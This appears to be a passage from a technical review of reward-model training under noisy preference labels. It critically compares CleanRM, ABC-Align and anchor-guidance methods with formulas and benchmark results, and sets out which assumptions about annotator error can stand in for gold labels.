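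The difficulty is finding the correct flip rates. The paper's proof that CleanRM can find them assumes that the estimates come to match the clean labels, and that similar texts include both good and bad ones. But each estimate is either at least 1 or at most 0, and it equals a clean label only when the relevant flip rate is zero. If label mismatch is measured by squared error and the costs are not rescaled, assuming no noise always gives the smallest mismatch. The implementation rescales the costs within each batch, which may change the outcome, but the theorem does not explain why the method works.

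In the experiments it did reduce squared error on clean test labels.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.107 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | 0.065 | 0.107 | 0.057 |
| TrainRef (best rival with clean labels) | 0.064 | 0.105 | 0.057 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all responses | 0.081 | 0.114 | 0.077 |
| CleanRM | 0.059 | 0.102 | 0.049 |

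SelectiveRM achieved at least three quarters of CleanRM's improvement without any clean labels. Estimating separate rates mattered more, as the fourth row shows. Squared error is a weak test of ordering, and CleanRM had a higher average absolute error than several rivals. But CleanRM did help in later training. When Pan and colleagues used the reward models to train an eight-billion-parameter language model, its safety score on HarmBench, a test that uses harmful requests, was 0.794 with CleanRM, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.665 with plain training.

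ABC-Align combines a few trusted labels with many from a "teacher", usually another model. At each step, it computes three gradients, which are directions for adjusting the reward model. The first comes from the trusted labels, the second from the teacher's labels on the same pairs, and the third from the teacher's labels on a much larger batch. It then adds them with weights a, 1 − a − b and b, respectively. When a = 1, the teacher's errors cancel on average, but the result varies a lot because it depends on few trusted labels. When a = 0 and b = 1, training uses only the teacher's labels on the larger batch.

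With unlimited teacher labels, the best weight on the trusted gradient is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the size of the teacher's bias, n is the number of trusted labels in the batch, and S is the part of their variance that the teacher's labels cannot account for. If B = 0.1 and S = 1, then a = 0.5 with 100 trusted labels and 0.99 with 10,000. Since B and S are unknown, ABC-Align adjusts the weights during training, using comparisons between two halves of each trusted batch. Whenever a is below one, a share 1 − a of the teacher's bias remains, so the method trades a possible floor for lower variance. (An extension in the paper removes the remaining bias over time.)

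Frankel and colleagues trained the final layer of a three-billion-parameter reward model. With about 800 trusted labels and a teacher whose labels were randomly flipped 20% of the time, ABC-Align reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an existing method that keeps a = 1 and 64% for training on the trusted labels alone. Random flips are the harmless kind of noise, so this test mainly measures how efficiently the method learns.

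A test with real reward models as teachers is more relevant because their mistakes clustered around style and formatting. One teacher agreed with the trusted labels on 66% of pairs. With about 3,900 trusted labels, training on those labels alone gave 66% accuracy, pooling them with the teacher's labels gave 64%, and ABC-Align gave 73%. But ABC-Align also reached 71% with a randomly initialised teacher that agreed with the trusted labels only half the time. That teacher should provide almost no information about which response is better, so some of the gain probably comes from something else, such as steadier training.

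The theory behind ABC-Align requires the trusted pairs to be a random sample from the same population as the other pairs. If a developer collects trusted labels mainly on easy factual questions, the correction will reflect the teacher's bias on those questions.

Anchor guidance addresses a different problem. Fang and colleagues model the value that people place on a response as a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot determine these numbers, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. The method therefore adds two coarse labels, or anchors, that record whether a response passes a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points on the standard bell curve that correspond to the two pass rates, then

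s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first 84% of the time and the second 50% of the time. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, which gives s = 1 and r = 1. The reward model learns from the comparisons and the anchors together.

Knowing s does not tell us when the majority is wrong, because in this model most people always prefer the response with the higher mean, whatever the standard deviations are. The theorem also assumes that anchors and comparisons reflect the same values, so anchors from annotators who prefer longer responses would repeat that bias. Anchors from a better-informed source could correct the bias, but they would violate this assumption.

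The anchors in the experiments came from other sources, which may explain much of the gain. An eight-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref scored 78.3% on RewardBench without anchors and between 80.7% and 83.1% with them. The public reward model that supplied one set of anchors scored 93.1%, so the new model may partly have copied a stronger one. On PPE, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy was 60.9% without anchors and between 60.5% and 61.3% with them. In tests with a smaller model, half the anchors worked almost as well as all of them.

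### What can replace gold labels?

Without gold labels, a developer has to assume something about how annotators err. Pan and colleagues list several assumptions from earlier work, including that similar examples share a clean label and that flip rates do not depend on the clean label. The table covers the main options for preference data.

| Assumption | What it provides | Could noisy labels contradict it? |
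|---|---|---|
| One response is certainly better, and annotators pick it more than half the time on every pair | A floor of zero | No |
| No flip rate exceeds a known limit | An upper limit on the floor | No |
| Errors concentrate near ties and favour neither response | A floor of zero | Partly, because disagreement should fall as the quality gap grows |
| Similar pairs share a certain clean label, and flip rates are constant | The flip rates, if annotators are mostly right | Partly, because η̃ should take only two values |
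| Annotators err independently, each with a fixed accuracy | Each annotator's accuracy, if they are mostly right | Partly, through patterns of agreement |

Noisy labels cannot contradict the first two assumptions, because any set of votes could have come from annotators who were right more often than not. The assumption about near-ties makes testable predictions. If each response has one true quality, for example, majorities should not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. MultiPref seems to fail a related test, because disagreement there did not fall as the gap between the language models grew. But passing such tests is weak evidence for the assumption. Annotators who add a bonus for length also disagree less as the gap between responses grows, but that gap includes the bonus as well as true quality.

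If annotators make errors independently, a developer can calculate their accuracy from agreement alone. Suppose A and B are equally often the better response, and annotator i is right with probability pᵢ on every pair. With qᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, annotators i and j agree with probability (1 + qᵢqⱼ)/2. Three annotators give three agreement rates, from which the developer can solve for the three unknown accuracies. For example, if annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, their accuracies could be 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, so the developer also has to assume that annotators are mostly right.

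A fourth annotator lets us test the assumption, because q₁q₂ × q₃q₄ should equal q₁q₃ × q₂q₄. A bias that only some annotators share would usually break this equality. If all four share the bias equally, the equality still holds, but the calculation then measures how closely each annotator follows that bias.

Vote splits provide another test when annotators are interchangeable. In the *TASTE* dataset, five designers judged each pair, and any two of them agreed 57.6% of the time on average. If designers judged independently and with the same accuracy on every pair, that accuracy would be 69.5%, and the votes would split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 on 16.5%, 38.6% and 44.9% of pairs. The actual shares were close, at 17.3%, 36.1% and 46.6%. But the same splits would appear if 69.5% of designers favoured the worse graphic on some or all of the pairs.
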